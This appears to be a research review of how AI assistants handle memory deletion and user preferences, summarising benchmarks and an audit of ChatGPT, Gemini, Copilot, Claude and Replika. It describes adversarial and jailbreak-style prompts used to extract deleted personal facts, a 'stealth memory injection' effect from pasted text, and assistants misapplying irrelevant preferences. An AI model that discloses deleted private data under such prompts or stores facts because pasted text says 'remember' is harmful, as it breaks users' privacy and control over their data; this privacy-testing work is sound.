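*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a July 2026 paper by Chen, Zhang and colleagues published by the business-software company Workday, compares several ways of carrying out the same deletion request. The researchers hid random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in long chat histories and had the system store the history as raw messages, as a list of key facts or as one-sentence summaries. There are more than five billion possible codes, so the baseline rate at which a system would guess a code it was never told is effectively zero.

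Chen and colleagues compared four methods of deletion with a control in which nothing changed. The simplest removed the code only from the raw messages. The second also had the model rewrite the affected summaries from the cleaned text. The third removed the code from the messages and summaries and discarded any entry left empty, and the fourth replaced the code everywhere with a redaction mark. After each method, they asked for the code again with direct questions, indirect questions about what the system remembered of the user, and jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak prompts, which try to get past a model's safeguards, imitated a developer demanding a dump of the memory.

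Removing the code only from the raw messages left it recoverable from the summaries in about 20% of cases with both Google's Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. All three methods that also treated the summaries reduced recovery to zero.

The code could be recovered from the summaries about 20% of the time whether or not it had been deleted from the original message, because most summaries had already dropped it. The other 80% is therefore not evidence that deletion worked. Where a summary did contain the code, deleting it from the original message made no measurable difference. Leila's allergy would probably survive deletion more often than a random code. Chen and colleagues found that summarising removed exact strings but left recall of ordinary facts nearly unchanged, and a good summary would keep a fact like an allergy.

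GPT-4o-mini refused every jailbreak prompt, before and after deletion. But when Chen and colleagues asked directly for the code in a test on 100 histories stored as raw messages, with nothing deleted, the model revealed it in 66% of cases. A tester who used only jailbreak prompts would have missed these disclosures. Saleh and colleagues also found that elaborate questioning added little. Of 3,088 successful recoveries across their questioning strategies, 3,081 came on the first question.

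Chen and colleagues ran the deletion tests on only 50 histories per setting, so finding no leaks is still consistent with a true leak rate of a few per cent. They also counted a leak only when the reply contained the exact code, a method that works much better for random codes than it would for information such as an allergy.

Saleh and colleagues tested what happens when no complete copy survives. They stored the three parts of a code as separate records and told the model the rule for combining them. The whole code appeared in none of the 1,248 memory states the models received, but one question still produced it in 62% to 99% of cases across three models. When the researchers left out one part, a number, no model gave the whole code, so a test that checks only for the whole code would have found no leak, even though the other two parts still appeared in at least 69 of every 104 replies.

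Saleh and colleagues found that the forgotten message could no longer be recovered after they deleted every summary that drew on it and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. This was the most favourable case, because their software had a complete list of each summary's sources. They also tried a filter that stopped the system from storing the code a second time, but it had no effect on the summary that already contained the code, so the system could still state it in a new chat.

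### Facts that return from unrelated records

A provenance graph tracks copies that the model made, but it can't connect two messages that the user wrote independently, such as Ohrimenko's example of "I live in Paris" and "I usually run next to river Seine". The second message isn't a reply to the first or derived from it, so it stays outside $\mathrm{Dep}(1)$ and survives unless the search for matching messages also finds it. Widening that search brings back the threshold problem. Ameur and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit because their proof assumes that each source message carries independent information. That assumption fails when, for example, a user gives her door code in two messages, and the system still has the code after she deletes one.

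Users' requests may also be unclear. Ohrimenko's tests specified which statement to remove, while real users are more likely to write "forget where I live". DeLLM stores each user message whole, so a request to forget Paris would delete an entire paragraph that mentions it once. Splitting messages into sentences would preserve the rest of the paragraph, but it would create more pieces that depend on one another with no arrow between them.

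Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, measured how often a model could recover deleted facts from other records. The model was trained to look facts up in a database instead of storing them in its weights. Each database entry has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as United States, capital, Washington, D.C. The researchers tested the model first with the database intact, then after deleting a fact and any entry that stated it under other names, and finally with the fact deleted and the database lookup switched off. Correct answers in the last condition must come from the model's weights. Any correct answers beyond those in the second condition must come from something else in the database.

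Their 12,228 deletions consist of 2,038 facts, each tested with six wordings of the question. With lookup switched off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases. With lookup on, it still answered correctly for 0.7% of deleted facts when using the database that came with the model, and for up to 13.6% when using databases that Raeesi and Roed had filled with related entries leading to the same answer. After they deleted the fact that Washington is the capital of the United States, for instance, an entry for the seat of the US government still led to Washington. Almost nothing of the deleted facts remained in the weights. What remained was in the retrieval graph, meaning the surviving entries and the routes by which a search could reach them.

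Even the 13.6% average understates the problem, because it includes a database about politicians on which the model got almost nothing right before deletion. The worst result was on direct questions about countries, where the model still gave the deleted answer in 45.6% of cases. Its score on those questions, which measures overlap with the correct answers, fell only from 63% to 47%.

Part of this may come from the design of the search, which returned the nearest entry even when none was similar enough to the question. Raeesi and Roed did not test a version that returned nothing in such cases, which might have leaked less. They used a single model with 382 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that had been deliberately trained to keep facts out of its weights. The near-zero figure for the weights therefore doesn't apply to commercial models that have learned from users' chats. The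 finding about related entries seems likelier to apply, since assistants also look up stored text by similarity. For example, Leila may have written in another chat that she carries an adrenaline pen because of tahini. Deleting every message that mentions sesame, and every reply that drew on one, would not remove that sentence.

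## Controlled tests of whether models follow, update and withhold preferences

Users want an assistant to keep most of the preferences they give it and to use them sensibly. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases that they can run on many models. They invent the users and write or generate the preferences themselves, so they know the right answer in each case, whereas they would have to guess it from a real person's chat history.

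A model should follow a user's preferences, update them when they change, and withhold them when they are irrelevant. If Leila has asked for recipes without sesame, the model should leave out the tahini. If she later says her doctor found that she was never allergic, the model should drop the restriction. If she wants help with a letter to her bank, the model should not mention sesame. A model that applied every stored preference to every task would do well on the recipes and badly on the bank letter, and some of the models in these tests come close to doing that.

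### Applying a preference

The easiest case is a preference that is already in the context and suits the request. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the memories of ten invented users and asked them to write messages on the users' behalf. Each memory had about 152 statements, mostly facts such as the user's financial situation, and included five preferences about how the assistant should write: a role, a format, a tone, a habit such as using emoji, and a nickname. These preferences were based on the personality options in ChatGPT's settings. The researchers put the whole memory into the context, in the layout ChatGPT used in September 2025.

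When a preference suited the message, eight of the ten models applied it in 81% to 89% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B in 69% and Mistral 7B in 50%. All ten models listed every preference when the researchers asked, so they had not overlooked the ones they failed to apply.

Models are much worse at following preferences that users mention in passing over months of chat. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. The average history had about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), roughly the length of a 400-page book. Each model read a history and chose which of five replies best suited that user. On questions about preferences that had not changed, the 25 models were right 27.9% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 54.8%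 of the time.

These scores look worse than everyday performance would, because Li and colleagues kept only the 9.4% of questions that five models all got wrong when tested without the history. This filter removed questions that a model could answer from general good sense. It also favoured questions where the most natural reply is wrong for the user, so a model that falls back on natural replies can score below chance, as GPT-5 did with 15.4%. When the researchers added questions that three or four of the five models had got wrong, average accuracy over the whole benchmark rose by 11.9 points.

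*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested standing instructions, which are closer to what a user does with a control. In simulated social-media feeds, users could tell an AI to show more or less of a topic, and the model then ranked posts a day, three days and a week later. The study tested eight combinations of model and memory software, using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All eight scored between 72.6 and 77.5 out of 100 on a measure that rewards putting the right posts near the top. These are among the better results in the benchmark, but a ranking score can't be read as the percentage of instructions obeyed.

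### Withholding a preference that does not belong

Over-personalisation is the use of a stored preference or fact where it is irrelevant, outdated or unwelcome. To measure it, Yoon and colleagues chose 39 formal pairs of recipient and task, such as a bank loan officer and a loan application, or a tax official and a discrepancy in a return. Three of the researchers independently judged which of a user's preferences belonged in each message, and they kept only the cases on which all three agreed. They also dropped situations where the right tone depends on the relationship, such as negotiating with a former partner. On average, 1.7 of a user's five preferences suited a message.

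In one case, a user who liked a humorous tone needed a letter applying for a personal loan, and one model's letter greeted the loan officer with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" In another, a message to a property insurer was signed "Rambo", the user's nickname.

The researchers scored each model on two measures:

$$\text{misapplication rate} = \frac{\text{unsuitable preferences applied}}{\text{all unsuitable preferences}}$$

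$$\text{appropriate application rate} = \frac{\text{suitable preferences applied}}{\text{all suitable preferences}}$$

A good model would have a low misapplication rate and a high appropriate application rate. A model that ignored its memory would score 0% on both, and one that applied everything would score 100% on both.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied |
|---|---|---|
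| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.2% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 60.3% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 49.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro put unsuitable preferences into formal letters almost as often as suitable ones, and Qwen3 235B Thinking did so slightly more often. GPT-5.2 was best at telling the two apart, but still applied two in five of the preferences it should have left out. Mistral 7B had the lowest misapplication rate only because it applied few preferences of any kind.

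Yoon and colleagues conclude that models turn personalisation up or down as a whole instead of choosing between preferences, but their figures support this only loosely. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, applied suitable preferences equally often, yet their misapplication rates were 41% and 74% respectively. Some models are therefore better than others at telling suitable preferences from unsuitable ones.

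Emoji and nicknames appeared in messages where they did not belong more consistently than roles or formats did. Some models' letters were also less effective when preferences were in memory, as rated by a model on a scale of one to five. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 4.9 to 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 4.6 to 4.2, while the scores of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 did not fall.

### What reasoning and extra instructions change

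Some models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Yoon and colleagues compared two model families with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning increased the use of both suitable preferences and unsuitable ones, such as a preference for jokes when the user is writing a visa application. In one example, the model listed the user's preferences as requirements (a school newsletter, a sarcastic tone, a teacher's point of view, the nickname "Joker") and ticked them off one by one.

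Instructions had a much larger effect. The researchers added two sentences telling the model to include only preferences that suited the task and to suppress any that would violate its norms. Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate fell from 86.5% to 12.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 53.0% to 14.0%, GPT-5.2's from 41.0% to 21.5% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 61.2% to 40.7%. Each model's use of suitable preferences fell by less than four percentage points. Reasoning also began to help once the sentences were added, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B misapplied fewer preferences than the ordinary version.

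The researchers say neither measure fully solves the problem, but the instruction moved Gemini from last to first among these four models. The original prompt had told the models that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", and Gemini may have followed this literally. The ranking in the table may therefore depend as much on how a model interprets that sentence as on how well it judges what belongs in a letter. Some of the remaining 12.8% may also be scoring error. DeepSeek-R1's judgments of whether a message showed a preference differed from a human annotator's on 11% of a sample of 300.

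In another test, every prompt reminded the model to judge whether the memory applied, but this did not help. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) paired everyday requests with single preferences. For each pair, the model had to decide whether to ignore the preference, use it to support the answer alongside general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to fall asleep to. The model should ignore the preference, because following it leads to recommending fast tracks.

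| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

The figures are the percentage of cases in which people or models chose the right label. When given three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people rejected all of them in 75% of cases. The best model did so in 12%, and GPT-5 never did.

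Feng and colleagues report that more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Performance fell from DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, but the smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst of all, and four models are too few to establish a trend. Part of the pattern may come from models favouring one label. GPT-4.1 was right in 96% of "dominate" cases but only 34% of "support" cases, as one would expect if it often answered "dominate" whatever the request. People also disagreed with the official label in one in seven "ignore" cases, so some of these were less clear-cut than the formal letters.

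When the researchers asked for full replies, the models rarely failed to use a relevant preference. More often, they narrowed the whole answer to the preference or added suggestions based on it that the user did not need. When asked about a gift for a cat, one model became more likely to choose words from an unrelated preference, such as "reunion" and "lively", and its answer drifted towards a party. Feng and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to reuse words already in the context.

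They tried to fix the problem by working backwards from the user's wording. For a request $q$ and a memory $m$, they estimate how likely each possible intention $i$ is:

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P_{\text{user}}(q \mid i, m) \cdot P(i \mid m)$$

The first factor is how likely a user with that intention would be to phrase the request this way. Someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have mentioned rhythm, so a request that mentions only sleep makes that intention less likely. The second factor is how plausible the intention was for this user before the request. The model ranks the intentions on each factor rather than calculating real probabilities, and the software picks the one with the best combined rank.

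With several preferences in memory, this method got 24% of the benchmark's cases entirely right, while the best of three simpler prompts got 7%. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, it got 73% right, compared with 48% for a plain prompt. Adding the reminder to the plain prompt lowered its score to 13%. A similar instruction had cut Gemini's misapplication rate by a factor of nearly seven, so a company could not assume that an instruction that worked on one model and one kind of request would work on another.

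### Requests to leave something out

In the tests so far, the model had to work out for itself that a preference did not belong. Jiang and colleagues also included cases where the user had asked the assistant to leave something out, or where mentioning it would be awkward. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 83.4%, failing about one case in six. GPT-5.5 scored 78.5% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 59.7%, both reading the user's full history. If Leila typed "stop bringing up my sesame allergy", she would be relying on the model to handle this kind of case.

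The models did worse on sensitive events such as a breakup, surgery or the loss of a job. They had to answer an ordinary question without mentioning the event unless the user raised it. Scores ranged from 38.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash with the full history to 77.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini revealed private information in 36.6% of its replies with the full history, but in only 6.5% when it worked from a short profile it had written from that history.

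A written profile did not help every model. Across three tests of restraint, GPT-5.5's score fell from 75.4% with the full history to 71.0% with its own profile. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats everything in the profile as safe to use, while Gemini treats it as background.

Removing the sensitive events from the full history raised the restraint score by 5.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.0 for Gemini. Adding 40 sensitive posts back alongside the short profile lowered the scores by 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively, while adding 40 ordinary posts changed them by less than one point. The differences are modest, but they fit the case for system-enforced controls, since the models showed more restraint when the sensitive material was not in the context.

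### Replacing a preference that has changed

Li and colleagues simulate long conversation histories in which events in the user's life can change their preferences. The user mentions the event but does not say in that conversation that a preference has changed, so the model has to infer it. To decide how often events should change preferences, the researchers surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about experiences they were planning. They found that 17.5% of these events clearly shifted several of the preferences people had linked to them. The simulation uses a similar rate of 15%.

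One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she wants the assistant to listen and enjoys replies full of gentle stories. Over the next two months her restaurant has a fire and wins a heritage award, and her preference changes to step-by-step plans. In December, the day before a radio debate about rezoning, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The correct reply is a three-step plan. One of the wrong replies, which would have suited her in September, asks her to picture an advocate walking through the city at dawn.

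To check whether people can infer a new preference from events such as a fire or an award, Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and what the user had written about the event. The majority chose the intended new preference on 87% of 60 questions, so someone who has the right passage can infer most of the changes.

Over the whole benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 52.8%, and ten of the 25 models scored below the 20% that guessing would give. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 32.2%, lower than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 47.8%. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was small, 25.1% against 27.9%. Most of the difficulty lies in working out a user's preferences from a long history, whether or not they have changed.

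The researchers examined wrong answers to see whether models were still following old preferences. One of the four wrong replies fits the user's earlier preference, so models would choose it in 25% of their wrong answers if errors were spread evenly. A higher rate suggests that they are still acting on the old preference. This "distractor rate" averaged 29.2%. All 25 models were above 25%, and the highest reached 37.8%.

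Models chose the outdated reply only slightly more often than chance would predict, and nearly all of the excess came from questions written by one of the three models used to generate them, OpenAI's o3. The rate was 38.2% on o3's questions, 25.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash's. The last two rates are close to chance. Models chose the outdated reply more often in some further tests, such as 47.7% of the time on shorter histories where the user had voiced the preference within the previous two weeks. Models probably do favour old preferences to some degree, but how strongly seems to depend a good deal on which model wrote the questions.

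A separate experiment on 200 questions is more useful to someone deciding how to use an assistant. Li and colleagues gave two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, different versions of the same history:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the new preference | 49.0% | 69.0% |
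| Notes the model had written from the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Cutting the history to the few relevant conversations did not help, so the length of the history was not causing the failures. Both models did better when the user said in one plain sentence that the preference had changed and what it now was. GPT-6 Astra gained 22 points, but even then it chose the wrong reply about half the time.

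Part of that shortfall may come from the replies the models had to choose from. When the two models were asked to name the preference expressed in a single reply, they were right only about 82% of the time. On the 42 questions where all three people had agreed, GPT-6 Astra answered 57% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 83% when the change was stated.

The last row of the table matters for products that keep a running summary of the user. The researchers had told the models to record any preference that changed, and the reason, but both models did worse with their own notes than with the conversations. Searching the history for passages related to the question also failed. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly worse than picking passages at random (22.1%). A message about a restaurant fire shares few words with a request for a confidence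 boost, so the search has little to match. A user who wants an assistant to drop an old preference is therefore better off saying so and stating the new one.

### Preferences that expire

Some preferences end without being replaced. For example, someone planning a cruise wants cruise advice only until the cruise is over. Jiang and colleagues tested whether models stop using such preferences by asking a question after a short-term interest had ended and having a judge record whether the reply still relied on it. Some of the failed replies were built around shipping a car, practising Spanish or making resin art, long after these had stopped being relevant to the user.

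How often models used an expired interest depended heavily on the memory software. GPT-5.5 did so in 25.7% of cases with a profile that it wrote and updated as it read the history, and in 51.4% with Mem0, the open-source memory program. Mem0 stores short facts and retrieves those closest in meaning to the question, and a fact about cruises stays just as close to a question about holidays after the cruise is over. Models that searched the user's files themselves used outdated interests in 37% to 40% of cases. They could find the evidence but often did not check whether it still applied.

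### The distance between a test and a product

In most of these experiments, the researchers decide what enters the context. Yoon and colleagues gave the model all 152 statements every time, while a commercial assistant has to choose which to retrieve. Retrieval could make the product better, if it leaves out the emoji preference when the user is writing to a bank, or worse, if it misses the one line about sesame. Companies also surround the memories with their own instructions, which they can change at any time. Two sentences of instructions cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate from 86.5% to 12.8%, so a model's published rate may be far from what its users experience.

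None of the tests uses a product's settings, such as a memory switch, deletion of a saved item or a button like ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again", so they can measure how well a model obeys text in its context but not whether the software keeps text out of that context. They also report averages over many cases, while a person who relies on one instruction needs to know how often it holds over many replies to similar requests.

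Invented users make exact scoring possible, but the correct answers are only as reliable as the process that produced them. In the formal letters, three people had to agree on each answer. In the long histories, a language model decided how an event such as a fire would change the kind of advice a user preferred. The rate of change came from surveys of 160 people, 139 of whom worked in data annotation or AI training. The users in *PersonaMem-v3* are more realistic in one respect, because they are based on records of more than a million interactions with social-media posts. But people seldom say why they linger on a post, so GPT-5.5 inferred their preferences from hashtags and behaviour, and the researchers kept those with enough repeated evidence. GPT-5.5 also checked the finished questions and was then one of the models tested on them.

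## Audits of live assistants

Researchers who build their own memory system can check its database for what a deletion left behind. With a commercial assistant, they have to work as customers do, giving it information through its website, using the settings, and asking questions to find out what it has retained. Single examples, like those Ohrimenko collected, can show that a control failed once, but not how often it fails. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude thousands of times, along with Replika, Luka's AI companion app.

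### Two invented users with 83 facts each

Jarin and colleagues invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, from diet and hobbies to passport numbers, surgery dates and drug use. They chose unusual values, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult, so that if an assistant stated one, it probably came from the account rather than from general knowledge.

In the ordinary chats, the user asked for help with something like an email or a visa application and mentioned these facts along the way, sometimes with typos and never with a request to remember them. In the other chats, the user pasted in a text that contained the facts and phrases such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite in the next message.

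The researchers used software to operate the assistants' websites through a browser, because developer interfaces do not include the consumer memory features. They ran about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026, using free accounts with default settings. They had picked nine assistants, but Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their memory features during the study, Mistral's free version allowed only about 25 messages a day, and Grok's bot detection blocked the software.

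The researchers questioned the accounts in three states: with chats and saved memories intact, after deleting only the chats, and after deleting both. In each state they asked for every attribute in four ways. One was a direct question, "Do you remember my...? If yes, tell me exactly." The other three, which they call adversarial, were a task that needed the fact, an urgent demand to complete a sentence beginning "my...", and a made-up scenario in which the speaker claimed a right to the information and pressed for a quick answer.

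The main measure is the leakage rate, the share of replies that gave the correct value. GPT-4.1 scored the replies, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 99% of a sample of 500. With two users, 83 attributes and three repetitions, each rate for the direct question is based on about 500 replies. These replies come from very few accounts, so one failed deletion on one account could change a rate substantially.

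### What the memory page leaves out

After deleting the chats but keeping the saved memories, Jarin and colleagues compared three ways of finding out what an assistant had stored. They opened the memory page in its settings, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute by name. The table gives the share of the 83 attributes that each method revealed at least once after the ordinary chats.

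| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |

Specific questions drew out only 42% of the attributes on average, and the memory page showed about half as many, a gap of 21 percentage points. After the pasted texts, the gap was slightly wider, at 25.5 points.

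The researchers conclude that the assistants hold information in an internal memory that users cannot see. That is probably right for ChatGPT, since OpenAI warns that its memory summary is incomplete. But the researchers' counting rule widens the gap between what the assistants appear to store and what their memory pages show. They counted an attribute as stored if the assistant got it right even once, so asking repeatedly made lucky guesses more likely to raise the assistants' count, but not the memory pages' count. The chats had also been removed only recently, so an assistant may still have been drawing on them when the researchers asked.

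Claude's memory page listed everything that specific questions could uncover after the ordinary chats and fell short by 3.6 points after the pasted texts, so a memory page can be nearly complete. On ChatGPT, Leila could find no mention of sesame on the page or in the answer to the general question, even though the assistant still had information about the allergy.

The wording of a question also affected which facts the assistants disclosed. Copilot denied having one user's date of birth when asked directly, then gave it in response to an adversarial prompt. With all its memory in place, Replika never gave a legal name when asked directly but gave one in 75% of replies to the urgent and scenario prompts. It also never disclosed health attributes when asked directly, but always did when a task called for them.

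With everything in place, the direct question had the highest average leakage rate, at 27.5%, compared with 20.0% for the tasks, 17.4% for the urgent prompt and 12.2% for the scenarios. The three adversarial prompts did reveal facts that the direct question had not, and the tasks were both the most productive and the least hostile of them. A user who asks for help with a medical form, for example, gives the assistant a task that needs health information without intending an attack. Someone checking whether a fact is gone would do better to set the assistant a few such tasks than to ask whether it remembers. The researchers call their techniques basic, so a determined attacker might get more.

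### What remained after full deletion

After the researchers had deleted the chats and the saved memories and waited 48 hours, all five assistants still gave some correct answers. The last column of the table is the study's headline result, the mean leakage over both kinds of chat and both kinds of question. The other columns compare answers to the direct question before and after the saved memories went. "Before" means that the chats were already gone. (Replika's two "before" figures follow from the published average for all five assistants.)

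| Assistant | Ordinary chats, before and after | Pasted text, before and after | Mean leakage after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0%, then 26.7% | 45.5%, then 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 26%, then 13.4% | about 21%, then 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8%, then 23.8% | 33.3%, then 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3%, then 0.0% | 21.4%, then 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1%, then 0.6% | 19.4%, then 5.0% | 2.1% |

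ChatGPT comes out worst in the last column partly because the average gives the direct question as much weight as the three adversarial prompts combined. If all four kinds of question counted equally, Replika would be worst at about 15.3%, followed by ChatGPT at about 13.0%. The order of the other three would not change.

Comparing leakage before and after deletion is more informative than the mean. Deleting everything made ChatGPT answer the direct question correctly only about a quarter less often after the ordinary chats, and a little over a third less often after the pasted texts. With Claude, deletion removed nearly all the leakage after the ordinary chats and about three quarters of it after the pasted texts.

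In Copilot, deletion made almost no difference after the ordinary chats, but the same steps removed nearly everything after the pasted texts. Jarin and colleagues report the sharp drop but do not explain it.

Copilot's memory page was empty after the ordinary chats, so the button that deletes all memories had nothing listed to delete. After the pasted texts, the page showed 39.8% of the attributes, and the button presumably cleared them. Copilot may therefore have kept what it learned in ordinary conversation somewhere that neither the button nor the deletion of chats reached, at least within two days. This pattern does not seem to be general, because Gemini's page was empty too and its leakage still fell to zero. A slip in the deletion procedure on one account or an update by Microsoft partway through the two months of testing could also have produced the difference. Two users are too few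 to tell these explanations apart.

### Whether the answers came from memory

An assistant can answer correctly without remembering anything, so the laboratory studies of deletion also measured how often assistants did so when they had never been told the fact. Jarin and colleagues do not describe testing an account that had never received the facts. Instead, they relied on the values being rare, which they checked with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For identity numbers, they generated 100 random values in the right format and picked from those that GPT-2 predicted least well. For names and medical conditions, they compared how well GPT-2 predicted the chosen value with how well it predicted common alternatives.

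This check works well for a passport number, which nobody would guess, but much less well for attributes with only a few possible values, such as gender, marital status or how often someone drinks. After the pasted texts and full deletion, the facts that ChatGPT still gave were mainly sexual orientation, relationship status, alcohol use and household details. The values may have been unusual, but an assistant that has to fill in a relationship status has a fair chance of guessing correctly.

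Some of ChatGPT's other answers are very hard to explain as guesses. After the ordinary chats and full deletion, it still disclosed one user's ulcerative colitis, the approval of an H-1B visa (an American work visa) and estrangement from parents. So part of the 26.7% is almost certainly real memory, but a modest rate of guessing could account for Claude's 2.1% and Gemini's 3.7%.

The researchers could easily have added a control for lucky guesses. Their two invented users had different facts, so scoring each account's answers after deletion against the other user's facts would have given a rough rate for them. The researchers also had a label for replies that stated a wrong value, but the published tables omit it. If an assistant gave wrong values about as often as right ones after a deletion, it was probably inventing answers.

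*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) tests a memory added to Google's Gemma 3 model that records which stored entries belong to each exchange, so that a deletion request can exclude exactly those entries. The model disclosed fewer deleted answers this way than when it was simply told to forget. But Ramesh also ran the model on the same conversation without the deleted exchange, and an attack could still tell the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange. Counting only disclosed answers would have missed this difference.

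The questions in *FORGETMENOT* may also have altered the accounts being tested. When an assistant correctly answers "Do you remember my medical condition?", its reply puts the condition into a new chat, from which the assistant could make a new memory. Leakage rose between the first and second states, from 17.4% to 20.5% for the urgent prompt and from 20.0% to 24.5% for the tasks, even though the researchers had deleted all the chats in between. Deleting chats should not increase leakage, so either the first round of questions created new memories or the rates vary by several points from one round to the next. Both are reasons not to read much into small differences between assistants.

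### Two days or thirty

Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours because the companies acknowledge that deletion takes time. Their wait was much shorter than the 30 days that OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* allows for removing a deleted chat from the company's systems. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* gives no limit on how long deletions and memory updates may take to propagate.

If a fact from a deleted chat comes up on the second day, deletion could therefore have failed or simply not have finished. The 30-day limit applies to when OpenAI erases its records, but ChatGPT could stop retrieving a deleted chat long before that, and OpenAI does not specify when it does. If Leila deleted the March chat on a Monday and ChatGPT brought up sesame on the Wednesday, she would reasonably think that the control had failed, but OpenAI could reply that it still had four weeks to finish the deletion.

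The Gemini results suggest that deletion may take time to work. The option that Google documents for deleting Gemini's saved memories was not available to the researchers, so they repeated the steps they had used to delete the chats. Leakage on the direct question then fell from 10.3% to zero after the ordinary chats and from 21.4% to 7.9% after the pasted texts. Clearing saved facts cannot explain the fall, because Gemini's memory page had been empty all along. Either the first deletion needed longer to take effect, or the second removed something that the first had missed.

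To separate slow deletion from failed deletion, a tester would have to ask the same questions after two days, a week, a month and perhaps six weeks, using separate accounts for each date so that earlier questions left no traces in later tests. Deletion would be slow if leakage fell to the never-told baseline within the company's time limit, and would have failed if leakage stayed level after the limit had passed.

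In the ChatGPT test, the researchers deleted all chats and saved memories but do not mention clearing the memory summary, which OpenAI's instructions also cover. OpenAI announced this summary, a running account of each user, in June 2026, when the audit was starting. If the free accounts in the audit already had one, it could have supplied many of the correct answers. In that case, ChatGPT failed a test of the steps an ordinary user would think to take. Whether it also fails when a user follows all of OpenAI's instructions is untested.

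The audit supports the claim that some accounts still disclosed private facts two days after the user had deleted everything visible. The evidence is fairly strong for ChatGPT and for Copilot after ordinary chats. Replika's figures are also high, but many of the facts it disclosed concerned mental health and drinking, and without a baseline it is hard to know how readily a companion app would agree with any suggestion of such problems.

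### Pasted text that contains "remember"

Suppose Leila's mother emails her, "Remember your sesame allergy when you book the flights." Leila pastes the email into an assistant and asks for a packing list. The assistant may treat "remember" as an instruction to itself rather than to Leila. Jarin and colleagues call this stealth memory injection, although their main tests involved no attacker and the pasted texts contained only the user's own information.

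Four of the five assistants stored more of the attributes after pasted text than after ordinary chats. An attribute counted as stored if it appeared on the memory page or in any answer to the direct questions. Copilot's storage rose from 39.8% of the attributes after ordinary chats to 65.1% after pasted text, Claude's from 31.3% to 47.0%, Gemini's from 33.7% to 44.6% and ChatGPT's from 80.7% to 84.3%. Replika's fell by about 12 percentage points.

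Some of the new material was sensitive. Claude stored no identifiers, such as names and passport numbers, after the ordinary chats, but it stored half of them after the pasted texts, including email addresses, phone numbers and legal names. Gemini stored none of the sensitive life events, such as a bankruptcy or a miscarriage, after the ordinary chats and all of them after the pasted texts. Rules against storing such things unprompted seem to fail when a pasted text appears to contain the user's request.

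It is less clear how much the word "remember" itself contributed. The pasted texts also presented the facts together in one message, while the ordinary chats scattered them over 10 to 14 turns with spelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment with 12 attributes, the user explicitly asked for each fact to be remembered, in chats otherwise identical to the ordinary ones. Most assistants stored more from the pasted text than from these requests. The compact form of the pasted text therefore probably mattered as well as the cue word, and a user who pastes a long medical letter without any such word might see some of the same effect.

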